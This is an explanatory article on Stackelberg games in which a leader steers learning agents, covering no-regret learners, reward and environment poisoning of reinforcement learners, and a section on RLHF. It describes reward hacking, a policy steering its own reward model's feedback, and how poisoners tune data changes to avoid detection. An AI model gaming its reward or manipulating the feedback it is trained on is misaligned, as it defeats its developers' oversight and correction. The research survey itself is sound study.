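# Stackelberg manipulation of learning agents: how a leader steers learners through their rewards and environment

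## What is a Stackelberg game, and what is a learning follower?

A Stackelberg game is a model in which one player, the leader, chooses a strategy before the other, the follower. The follower sees the leader's strategy and picks the response that serves it best, and the leader anticipates this response when choosing. Economists built the model to describe competing firms. Security planners now use it to schedule patrols that an attacker can watch, and computer scientists use it to study what happens when one party shapes the experience another learns from.

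Stackelberg manipulation of learning agents concerns that last case, in which the follower is a learner, usually a program, that does not know the game and adjusts its behaviour based on its past results. Such programs are common. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the example of sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads who leave their decisions to algorithms. A leader who understands how the program updates can influence its later behaviour by choosing what it experiences. The leader might be a teacher planning exercises, a platform setting fees or an attacker tampering with training data, and much the same mathematics applies to all three. Depending on the field, papers call the leader the "optimizer", the "principal" or the "attacker".

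Stackelberg games are named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book on competition between firms appeared in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). Suppose two firms sell the same good and each decides how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm can fix its output first and let the other see it, it makes 6 units. The other firm's most profitable reply is 3, so the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, by Wako and Ohta, reports that Stackelberg did not expect this arrangement to last because he thought the follower would sooner or later try to lead. If both firms produce the leader's 6 units, the price in this example drops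 to zero. A learning program is a steadier follower than a rival firm because its designers fix its updating rule in advance, and most such rules contain no step for taking the lead.

### A small game in full

In the table below the leader chooses the row and the follower chooses the column. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

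Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. Up gives the leader a higher payoff than Down whether the follower plays Left (2 against 1) or Right (4 against 3), so the leader plays Up. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left, which gives it 1 rather than 0, and the leader gets 2. Up/Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

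If the leader can commit, it fixes a strategy that the follower observes and the leader cannot take back. The follower then plays a best response, the action that gives it the highest payoff against that strategy. If the leader commits to Down, the best response is Right, and the leader gets 3. This is more than it earned without commitment, even though Down looked like the worse row. The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would like to switch to Up and collect 4, and a follower who suspected this would go back to Left.

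The leader can do better still by committing to randomize between Up and Down. If it plays Up with probability p, Left pays the follower p on average and Right pays 1 − p, so Right is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. While the follower plays Right, the leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so it raises p to 1/2 and earns 3.5. If p is above 1/2, the follower switches to Left and the leader earns 1 + p, which is never more than 2.

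Mixing helps the leader because always playing Down gives the follower a stronger reason to choose Right than it needs (a payoff of 1, against 0 for Left). The leader only has to make Right no worse than Left, so it can play Up half the time. This lowers the follower's payoff from 1 to 1/2. The leader's gain also depends on the follower seeing only the odds, not the result of the coin toss. A follower who saw the result would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average 2.5, less than it gets from always playing Down.

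In this game, committing to Down raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, two thirds of the total gain from commitment, and randomising adds the last half point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the same payoffs and concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic play captures none of the gain, which can't be right for this game.

At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and 3.5 depends on its choosing Right. If it chose Left the leader would get 1.5. The usual definition settles such ties in the leader's favour. The Stackelberg value is the most that a leader can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy against a best-responding follower, on that reading of ties:

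V = max over x of [ max over b in BR(x) of u₁(x, b) ]

Here x is the leader's strategy, possibly a lottery, BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to it, and u₁ is the leader's payoff. In this example, the leader can do almost as well without the convention. With p = 0.49, the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader still earns 3.49. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a small change of this kind works in general, provided that no follower action is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action or mixture of actions does at least as well against everything the leader could play. If that condition fails, the leader may be unable to break a tie. For example, when two actions always give the follower the same payoff, no change to the leader's strategy will make the follower prefer one of them, so the leader depends on the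 follower choosing the one that is better for the leader.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, under this definition, a leader who commits does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This is because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy and let the follower respond. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the leader gains nothing extra by moving first.

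For larger tables, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that linear programming finds the best commitment in a two-player game. The method takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each action j it looks for the leader's best lottery among those that make j a best response:

maximise Σᵢ xᵢ u₁(i, j)
subject to Σᵢ xᵢ u₂(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ u₂(i, k) for every follower action k,
with every xᵢ ≥ 0 and the xᵢ summing to 1.

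The xᵢ are the probabilities of the leader's actions, and u₂ is the follower's payoff. The program is linear in the xᵢ, so computers can solve it quickly even when it is large. The leader solves one program for each follower action and keeps the solution with the highest payoff for the leader. In the small game, the program for Left requires p ≥ 1/2 and gives the leader at most 2, at p = 1. The program for Right requires p ≤ 1/2 and gives the leader at most 3.5. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, later combined these programs into one.

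### A follower who learns from experience

So far the follower has known its payoffs and seen the leader's commitment. Replace it now with a player who meets the same game for T rounds and has only the record of past rounds to go on. It cannot best respond to a strategy that nobody has announced, so theorists judge it by a weaker standard, called regret. Write aₜ for the leader's action in round t and bₜ for the follower's. The follower's average regret is

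R(T) = (1/T) × [ max over b of Σₜ u₂(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u₂(aₜ, bₜ) ]

with both sums running over all T rounds. The first sum is what the follower would have earned by playing the single best action throughout, and the second is what it did earn. A no-regret learner is one whose expected average regret goes to zero as T grows, whatever the leader does.

This formula holds the leader's moves fixed. It measures how another action would have done against the moves the leader actually made, and leaves out how the leader would have reacted if the follower had behaved differently. This matters a great deal for manipulation, because a learner can have no regret in this sense and still have been steered to an outcome it would have been better off avoiding.

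Low regret also requires some randomness. In each round of the small game, one column gives the follower 1 and the other gives 0. Suppose the follower uses a deterministic rule, such as always playing the column with the better record so far. A leader who knows the rule can play Down whenever the follower is about to play Left and Up whenever it is about to play Right. The follower then gets 0 in every round, while one of the two columns would have given it 1 in at least half of the rounds, so its average regret is always at least 1/2. Hartline proves the same bound for every deterministic rule in the worst case.

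Exponential weights, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights, is a standard rule that avoids the trap. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner plays action b with probability proportional to (1 + η) raised to the power U_b, where U_b is the total payoff b would have earned so far and η is a learning rate. If η = 1 and the leader has played Down, Down, Up, then Right would have earned 2 and Left 1. Their weights are 4 and 2, so the learner plays Right with probability 2/3. With a learning rate suited to the number of rounds, the expected average regret after T rounds with k actions is at most 2√(ln k / T). The learner needs to know the payoff every action would have earned, including the ones it did not take. Other no-regret rules need only the payoff of the action taken.

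This is enough for the leader to approach the Stackelberg value without announcing its strategy. Suppose the leader plays Up with probability 0.4 in every round. Right is then worth 0.6 to the follower and Left 0.4, so the follower loses 0.2 in expectation each time it plays Left. After 10,000 rounds, the bound on its average regret is about 0.017, so it can have played Left in at most about 8% of rounds. The leader averages at least 3.23, compared with 3.4 against a follower that knew the strategy from the start. Raising the probability of Up to 0.49 would increase that 3.4 to 3.49, but the follower would lose only 0.02 per round by playing Left, and the same 8% guarantee would take a million rounds. The leader therefore has to weigh the value of a commitment against the time the follower needs to learn how to respond to it.

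The leader can change its lottery over time, and how much it can gain by doing so depends on the kind of learner. Exponential weights is mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. A no-swap-regret learner meets the stricter condition that it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

### Learners whose actions have consequences

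In a repeated matrix game, the players face the same payoff table every round. For many learners, though, an action also affects the situation they face next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to find a good policy by trial and error.

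To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A lower γ makes distant rewards count for less.

A delivery robot is either at the depot or at the market. In each round it can work where it is or travel to the other place. Work earns a reward of 1 at the depot and 2 at the market, while travel takes the whole round and earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot that always works at the depot has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one that always works at the market has a return of 20. A robot that starts at the depot, travels to the market and works there from then on has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. The best policy is therefore to travel when at the depot and work when at the market. This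 policy is deterministic, and Garrido-Merchán notes that a deterministic policy is always enough for an agent alone in an MDP. The leader in the matrix game benefited from randomizing only because another player was going to respond to it.

### Three levers

A leader can try to steer a learner through its own moves, the learner's rewards, or the way the environment responds.

In the matrix game, the leader used only its own moves and left the payoffs unchanged. The follower's experience changed only because the leader's play did.

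When a leader steers a follower through rewards, it matters a lot whether the leader actually pays them or falsifies them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who commits to both a strategy and payments that depend on the outcome. They find that the best combination is quick to compute for some classes of game and NP-hard for others, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. In the small game, the leader could commit to Up and promise the follower 1 if the outcome is Up/Right. Right then gives the follower the same payoff as Left, and the leader nets 4 − 1 = 3, which is no better than committing to Down and worse than the free lottery. If the leader can instead alter the follower's record so that Up/Right appears to give the follower 2, it can play Up every time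 and keep the whole 4, while the follower's true payoff is 0.

The robot responds to rewards in the same way. A leader who wants it to stay at the depot only needs to raise the reward there above 1.8, because a steady reward of 1.8 gives a return of 18, the same as the trip to the market. Adding 5 to every reward would not change the robot's behavior, because it adds 50 to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged.

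The leader can also steer the robot by making the road less reliable, without changing the rewards. Suppose a trip from the depot succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the robot there and wastes the round. A robot that keeps trying has a return V that satisfies V = 0.9 × [20q + (1 − q)V]. This falls to 10, the value of working at the depot, when q is 1/9. If more than eight trips in nine fail, the robot's best policy is to work at the depot.

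## In what sense is a training-time attack a Stackelberg game?

An attacker who inflates the robot's reward at the depot moves first and plans around the robot's reply, as a Stackelberg leader does. The attacker's move is a choice of environment, and the reply is the policy that training produces in it. Researchers write this as a two-level problem, meaning an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, state it for an attacker who can edit both rewards and transitions:

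minimise Cost(M̂, M) over all poisoned environments M̂
subject to ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε for every policy π other than π†.

M is the original environment, M̂ is the poisoned one, and the cost measures how far M̂ departs from M. π† is the target policy, which the attacker wants the learner to adopt. ρ(π, M̂) is the score that policy π earns in the poisoned environment, and ε is the margin by which π† must outscore other policies. In the inner optimisation, the learner looks for the policy with the highest score, and the constraint ensures that it finds π†.

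Suppose the robot starts at the depot, and the attacker wants it to work there for good. The attacker can change only the reward for depot work and wants a margin of 1 in discounted return. A depot reward of 1.8 would give the robot a return of 18, the same as moving to the market. To reach 19, the attacker has to raise the reward from 1 to 1.9, a change of 0.9.

The robot never reaches the market, so what it would do there makes no difference. Rakhsha and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every policy visits every state. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the learner match the target policy in the states it visits.

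| Stackelberg game | Training-time attack |
|---|---|
| Leader | Attacker |
| Leader's possible strategies | Environments or datasets the attacker can produce |
| Commitment | The poisoned environment, fixed before the learner trains |
| Follower | Learner |
| Best response | The policy with the highest score in the poisoned environment |
| Leader's payoff | Minus the attack cost, provided the learner adopts the target policy |

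### Where the match is loose

A Stackelberg leader normally chooses among moves the game already allows, while an attacker may change the game itself. This distinction is less sharp when the leader's actions affect the follower's environment. Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a shopping site whose owner sets the page transitions, advertisements and bonuses for a user. Once the owner fixes a policy, the user faces an ordinary MDP, so the owner has shaped the user's environment through moves the game already allows.

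If an action always gives the follower a lower payoff than some other action, whatever the leader does, no commitment will make the follower choose it, but falsifying the payoff table can. The attack still formally fits the Stackelberg model if editing the environment counts as the leader's move in a larger game. Zhang, Chen and Parkes interpret their problem this way in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, where an interested party changes the environment and the agent then best responds.

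The attacker in the formula also has one acceptable outcome and a cost for reaching it, whereas a Stackelberg leader has a payoff for every outcome and takes the best it can get. One could write the attacker's aim as a payoff that is minus infinity whenever the learner does anything else, but Mohammadi and colleagues point out that hardness results for Stackelberg games with states do not carry over directly to their attack problem.

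In some settings, choosing the target policy in advance makes the leader's problem much easier. Conitzer and Sandholm's method needs one linear program for each possible response. In an MDP each response is a policy, and with 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion deterministic policies. A leader who has already chosen the target needs only one program. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives that program for a leader who pays incentives. It has one inequality for each state and each action the target policy does not take in that state, so 80 in this example.

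*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008) proves that the problem is NP-hard if the leader instead wants the policy it values most among those it can induce within a budget. In the proof, the agent can take or leave each of a series of items. Taking an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the leader the item's value. The leader has to decide which items to reward the agent for taking. This is the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in which one chooses the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited capacity.

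Another difference is how ties are broken. The Stackelberg value assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, but an attacker has no reason to expect this. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that an indifferent agent picks whatever is worst for the interested party, which game theorists call the weak version of the Stackelberg problem. The margin ε makes the target strictly better than every alternative, so the tie-breaking rule no longer matters. It also covers learners that stop slightly short of the optimum, since Mohammadi and colleagues require every policy within ε of the best to match the target.

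Requiring the target policy to be strictly optimal can make it impossible to induce. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between a depot and a market, and its reward depends only on its location. Staying at the depot is strictly better than moving only if the depot has the higher reward, and staying at the market is strictly better only if the market does. Both conditions can't hold, so "stay wherever you are" can never be the unique best policy, whatever rewards the leader sets. Zhang and Parkes note that this problem disappears when rewards can also depend on the action.

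Finally, the learner may never see the leader's commitment. In repeated play, a no-regret learner can still come to the leader's preferred response without any announcement. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader, which is right for a game played once but too strong for repeated play. Rakhsha and colleagues study attacks with and without an observed commitment. Their offline agent receives the whole poisoned environment and plans in it, much like a textbook follower. Their online agent knows neither the rewards nor the transitions, and sees only the result after the attacker alters the reward or the next state at each step. Because this agent may never settle on one policy, the attacker tries to limit the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target, and measures the size of its own changes as an average per step.

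A textbook follower also responds to its true payoffs, whereas a learner with falsified rewards tries to maximize the false ones. Most work on poisoning assumes that the learner does not account for possible tampering. A learner that does can become the leader by committing to a cautious training rule before the attacker acts.

### From policy teaching to poisoning

The mathematics of forcing a policy on a reinforcement learner began as a way to help learners, or at least to bargain with them openly. In 2008, Zhang and Parkes called this problem policy teaching. Their examples are a teacher who gives gold stars for correct answers, parents who allow more television if a child comes straight home, and a firm that offers discounts. The agent has its own reward R, the interested party adds an incentive Δ, and the agent plans using R + Δ. Incentives cannot be negative, and their expected total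 must stay within a limit.

The interested party usually does not know R, so it guesses, offers incentives that would work if the guess were right, and watches what the agent does. If the agent doesn't respond as intended, the guess was wrong, and the agent's behaviour rules out other candidates for R too. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to cases where the interested party sees only part of the agent's behaviour or cares about only part of its policy, and tests it on a simulated advertising network.

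A parallel line of work started from training data. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defined machine teaching as the search for the best training set when the learning algorithm and the desired model are both given, with education as one of its uses. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to locate, to within 0.001, a threshold between 0 and 1 that separates negative examples from positive ones. It needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold can teach it with two examples, one just on either side.

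The teacher has to anticipate how the learner will respond, as a Stackelberg leader does. Suppose a learner fits a line y = θx, and a teacher wants it to learn the true slope, θ = 2, from one example at x = 1. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the example (1, 2) is enough. Ridge regression pulls estimates towards zero, so with a penalty weight of 1 it would learn θ = 1 from the same example. The teacher would have to show it the false example (1, 4) for it to learn θ = 2.

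Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat the attacker as the teacher. The attacker minimises the sum of the learned model's distance from the attacker's target model and the effort spent changing the data, while the learner fits the changed data as usual. By 2020 the two lines of research had merged. Rakhsha and colleagues call poisoning mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with the adversary as teacher, and list Zhang and Parkes's work on incentives among earlier studies of reward poisoning.

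Benign and hostile versions can share the same mathematics because the two-level problem specifies only a target, a cost and a rule for how the learner responds. It leaves out why the leader wants the target and whether the learner actually receives the rewards it trains on. In the robot example, both leaders solve the same problem and add 0.9 to the reward for depot work. If the leader delivers the extra 0.9 each round, the robot's return is 19, more than the 18 it would have had from moving to the market. If the leader only falsifies the record, the robot's recorded return is 19 but its real return is 10.

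More generally, an agent that receives real, non-negative incentives cannot end up worse off, since it could have kept its old policy and collected at least its old rewards. This is not guaranteed if the leader can impose fines or record rewards that the agent never actually receives.

The cost term also differs, since it is mostly money for a parent or a firm but represents the risk of discovery for a poisoner. The attack depends on how the poisoner measures that risk. Mei and Zhu illustrate this with records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. The fitted trend falls by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide the warming. If the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, the attack that minimizes it alters a single year, by about 172 days according to their formula, which anyone looking at the data would notice. If the cost is the sum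 of the squared changes, the attack tilts the whole series and moves no year by more than about 5 days. An attacker who fears inspection would choose the second attack, although it changes almost every record.

Concealment and harm need not go together. For example, the teacher of the ridge learner misstates a data point so that the learner reaches the correct result. Zhu and colleagues distinguish honest teachers, who must label every example correctly, from lying ones, who may use any label. The distinction is about method and doesn't depend on whose interests the teaching serves.

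### Learning from human feedback as a leader–follower game

Reward design fits the same scheme even when nobody is attacking. Garrido-Merchán treats a reward function as a commitment by the designer and the trained agent's policy as the follower's best response. He applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to maximise

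E[r] − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the language model's policy, π₀ is a reference policy, KL measures how far apart the two policies are, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. Garrido-Merchán treats the designer, who picks the reward model and β, as the leader, and the process that optimises the policy as the follower. On this reading, reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what its designers wanted, is a best response to a badly specified commitment. He compares it to a contractor who maximises what a badly written contract pays for.

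This explains why a better optimiser doesn't cure reward hacking, since a more capable follower will find the gap in the contract more reliably. It also gives β a clear role as a limit on how far the follower can go to exploit the gap. But a Stackelberg leader is supposed to foresee the follower's best response, and a designer whose reward gets hacked did not. The framing therefore describes the order of moves well but doesn't explain the designer's mistake. It also leaves out the leader in a training-time attack on RLHF, an outsider who corrupts the comparisons before the developers fit the reward model to them.

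A further difficulty is that designers can change their minds. Garrido-Merchán lists this among his open problems: a leader that can be retrained is not committed. In practice developers often do collect new comparisons on the current model's answers and refit the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, therefore reverse the roles. The policy leads, because its answers determine the data on which the reward model trains next, and the reward model follows. A policy that took this into account would maximise an effective reward

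r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

for answer y to prompt x. I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters if that answer counted slightly more in its training data, and g is the direction of shift that raises the policy's average score. The last term is therefore positive when giving the answer more often would make the reward model more generous to the policy. Standard training methods leave it out.

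Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy that steers its own reward model behaves better than a short-sighted one, provided the feedback is sound. If the reward model overrates a bad answer, giving that answer more often produces feedback that lowers its score at the next refit. A policy that looks ahead therefore has a reason to avoid the answer, while a short-sighted policy keeps exploiting the error. Their derivation assumes that the reward model's training problem has a single best solution, which is generally not true for neural networks. The sign of the steering term also depends on the people giving feedback. If an answer fools them into rating it even higher than the reward model does, the term favours giving it more often.

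*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assigns the roles differently again. Both players are policies. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees that answer and tries to produce one that people would prefer.

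## How much can a leader gain against a learner by play alone?

A leader who cannot change the learner's rewards, records or environment can still influence what the learner learns through its own moves. In the small two-by-two game, playing the same mixed strategy for T rounds earned the leader close to the Stackelberg value V per round. The same approach works against no-regret learners in general. A leader who knows both players' payoffs can sometimes earn much more by changing its strategy during play.

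### The Stackelberg value as a floor

Deng and colleagues prove the general guarantee as follows. Let x be the leader's best commitment and b the response it is meant to produce. At x, the action b may only tie with other actions, but if no follower action is weakly dominated, there is another lottery, x′, against which b beats every other action by some amount κ > 0. The leader mixes a little of x′ into its commitment and plays

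x* = (1 − δ)x + δx′

in every round. Now b is better than every alternative by at least δκ, so the learner loses at least δκ in expectation each time it plays something else. If its total regret over the game is at most R, it can do this in at most R/(δκ) rounds. In all the other rounds the leader earns V, minus a small amount proportional to δ for the mixing.

In the two-by-two game with V = 3.5, x is an even mix of Up and Down, x′ is Down alone and κ is 1, so playing Up with probability 0.49 corresponds to δ = 0.02. A smaller δ sacrifices less of the leader's payoff but makes the learner slower to settle on the response the leader wants. If total regret grows like √T, shrinking δ like 1/T^(1/4) best balances these effects, and the gap between V and the leader's average payoff then shrinks at the same rate. The leader needs to know the payoff table but not which no-regret algorithm the learner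 uses.

In some games, such as constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, V is also the most that the leader can get. Over T rounds, the leader plays its moves with some overall frequencies, and a no-regret learner earns about as much as the best single reply to those frequencies would. The leader gets the rest, which is about what it would have earned by committing to the same frequencies from the start, so it cannot get much more than V. This limit depends on the learner's regret guarantee, because a leader can outguess a deterministic learner in every round.

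V is also the most a leader can average in the long run against a no-regret learner with only two actions. Deng and colleagues show that this limit holds against any no-swap-regret learner, and with two actions every no-regret learner is also a no-swap-regret learner. There are only three ways to replace actions: switch everything to the first, switch everything to the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so it is small if both of those are small. No plan can therefore average more than 3.5 in the long run in the two-by-two game. The leader can beat V only if the learner has at least three actions and interests that are not directly opposed to the leader's.

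### Mean-based learners

The leader also needs to predict the learner. Let σ_b(t) be the total payoff that action b would have earned in the first t rounds. A learner is γ-mean-based if it plays b with probability at most γ whenever σ_b(t) is more than γT below the total of some other action. It is mean-based if γ goes to zero as T grows.

For exponential weights with three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds and the usual learning rate, an action whose total is 500 behind the best gets a probability of about 0.5% at most. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, credit the definition to a 2018 paper on auctions by Braverman and colleagues, who showed that many standard algorithms fit it. These include:

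- follow-the-regularised-leader, a family that contains exponential weights and picks the mix of actions with the highest past payoff minus a penalty for extreme mixes;
- follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals and plays the highest;
- Exp3, a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took.

Durmann and Kleber add a version of ε-greedy, which usually plays the action that looks best and occasionally plays a random one.

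Being mean-based is different from having no regret. Regret measures how well the learner did in the past, while the mean-based condition restricts what it will do next. Fictitious play, which always chooses the action with the best record, is mean-based but deterministic, so a leader can give it large regret. Durmann and Kleber also prove a limit on how predictable a learner can become if it sees only the payoffs of its own actions: it has to keep experimenting, and its γ cannot shrink faster than 1/√t after t rounds.

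Someone who can add up a mean-based learner's past payoffs can therefore roughly predict its next action without knowing which algorithm it runs.

### A game in which changing course pays

Deng and colleagues use a game with two rows and three columns to show how much a leader can gain this way. In the version below, the leader chooses the row, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
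|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants Bottom/Right, the only cell where its payoff is positive, but the follower's best reply to Bottom is Mid. If the leader commits to Bottom with probability q, the follower gets 0.1 − 1.1q from Left, 2q − 1 from Mid and 0 from Right. The follower therefore chooses Left when q is below 1/11, Right when q is between 1/11 and 1/2, and Mid when q is above 1/2. The leader gets 0 from Left and −2 from Mid. From Right it gets 4q − 2, which is negative when q is below 1/2 and 0 when q is 1/2. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

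Now the leader plays the game for 1,000 rounds against a learner that always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far. The leader plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| After round | Leader's current move | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Highest total | Leader's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Top | 25 | −250 | 0 | Left | 0 |
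| 500 | Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left and Right | 0 |
| 775 | Bottom | −225 | −225 | 0 | Right | 450 |
| 1,000 | Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | Mid and Right | 900 |

Once the leader switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the best reply, worth 1 per round against 0 for Right and −1 for Left. But the learner chooses by total payoff so far, and Mid needs 500 rounds of Bottom to make up for its losses in the 500 rounds before the switch. Left leads by only 50, so after 50 rounds of Bottom it falls behind Right, whose total has stayed at 0. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, each worth 2 to the leader, and Mid catches up just as the game ends.

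The leader averages 0.9 per round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. It would average 1 if the learner switched away from Left immediately, and Deng and colleagues get arbitrarily close to 1 by letting the payoff of 0.1 shrink as T grows.

Exponential weights moves between actions more gradually, which lowers the leader's payoff. With a learning rate of √(ln 3 / T), the same schedule gives the leader an average payoff of about 0.5 over 1,000 rounds and about 0.85 over 100,000. Most of the loss comes at the start, when Left is only slightly better than Right and the learner takes a long time to settle on Left.

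In the example with 1,000 rounds, the learner ends with no regret. It earned 50 from Left while the leader played Top, lost 50 before it abandoned Left, and then earned nothing from Right. Its total is 0, and the best single action would also have earned 0. However, it would have earned 450 more by playing Mid instead of Right during the last 450 rounds. Swap regret counts that kind of replacement, while ordinary regret does not, which is why a no-swap-regret learner holds the leader to V.

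The leader can't profitably repeat the plan in this game. After round 1,000, it would have to play Top for another 4,500 rounds to bring the learner back to Left, because Left's total is at −450 and rises by only 0.1 per round. The learner would keep playing Right during those rounds, and the leader would lose 9,000. So the leader needs to know roughly when the game will end, or be free to leave it.

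A leader can sometimes exploit even a learner that forgets. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) considers projected gradient ascent, a rule that shifts probability a little towards the actions that just had the highest payoffs. If a step would push a probability below zero, the rule moves to the nearest valid mix, so an action does not keep accumulating a deficit as Mid did. The rule's regret is at most of order √T on every stretch of rounds, including the whole game. Even so, the paper describes a three-by-three game with a Stackelberg value of 1/3 in which the leader averages 1/2 by changing its action each time the learner has put all its probability on one action.

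### Steering the learner's totals

The leader's plan in the two-by-three game can be drawn as a path on a map. Only the differences between the learner's totals matter, so the learner's state is a point whose coordinates are Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Top changes these by (+0.1, −1), and each round of Bottom by (−1, +1). The map has three regions, one where each action has the highest total, and the learner's behaviour depends on which region the state is in. The plan takes the state from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then across the border between Left and Right at (0, −450), and finally to (−450, 0), where Mid's region begins.

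While the learner plays Right, the leader's payoff is twice the change in Mid's total. The leader loses 2 when Top lowers that total by 1 and gains 2 when Bottom raises it by 1. While the learner plays Left, the leader can lower Mid's total without losing any payoff. The leader therefore profits by lowering Mid's total while the learner plays Left and raising it again while the learner plays Right. Checking the possible paths shows that no plan averages more than 0.9 against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total.

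Deng and colleagues treat the general case as a control problem, in which the leader steers a system whose state changes with each move. For a learner with N actions, the state has N − 1 coordinates. A plan is a list of lotteries α₁, α₂, … and the fraction of the game, t₁, t₂, …, that the leader spends on each. Its value per round is

U = Σᵢ tᵢ u₁(αᵢ, bᵢ),

where bᵢ is the action with the highest total during leg i. (If a leg crosses a border, one splits it there.) They prove that the highest achievable U is also the most that a leader with a schedule fixed in advance can guarantee per round against every mean-based learner, up to an arbitrarily small loss. The leader can therefore plan as if the learner always followed the highest total, provided the game is long enough.

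Two features simplify the problem. Within one region, only the average of the leader's moves matters, so the leader can replace several legs there with a single one. The regions also look the same at every scale, so a plan for 1,000 rounds can be stretched to 10,000. If a path ends where it began, or at an enlarged copy of its starting point, the leader can repeat it indefinitely and keep the same average. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best plan is always either a path of at most N legs from the origin or a repeatable path of at most N legs. They did not have a method for finding it.

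### Can the leader compute the best plan?

In small games, a computer can find the leader's best play by working backwards from the last round. Exponential weights responds only to the total payoff of each of the learner's actions, and these totals depend only on how many times the leader has played each of its own actions. The computer therefore needs to find only the best move for each possible set of counts. With two leader actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about 500,000 possible pairs of counts. With M actions and T rounds, the number of cases grows roughly like T to the power M, so this approach soon becomes impractical as the leader gets more actions.

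In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) gave the first evidence that the leader's best play cannot be computed efficiently in general. For a leader facing fictitious play, they built games that encode the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some route visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The leader can earn T in total if such a route exists, and at most T − 1 otherwise, so an efficient algorithm for finding the exact optimum would also solve this NP-hard problem. The result is limited because a difference of one point over the whole game hardly matters to a leader, and because fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm.

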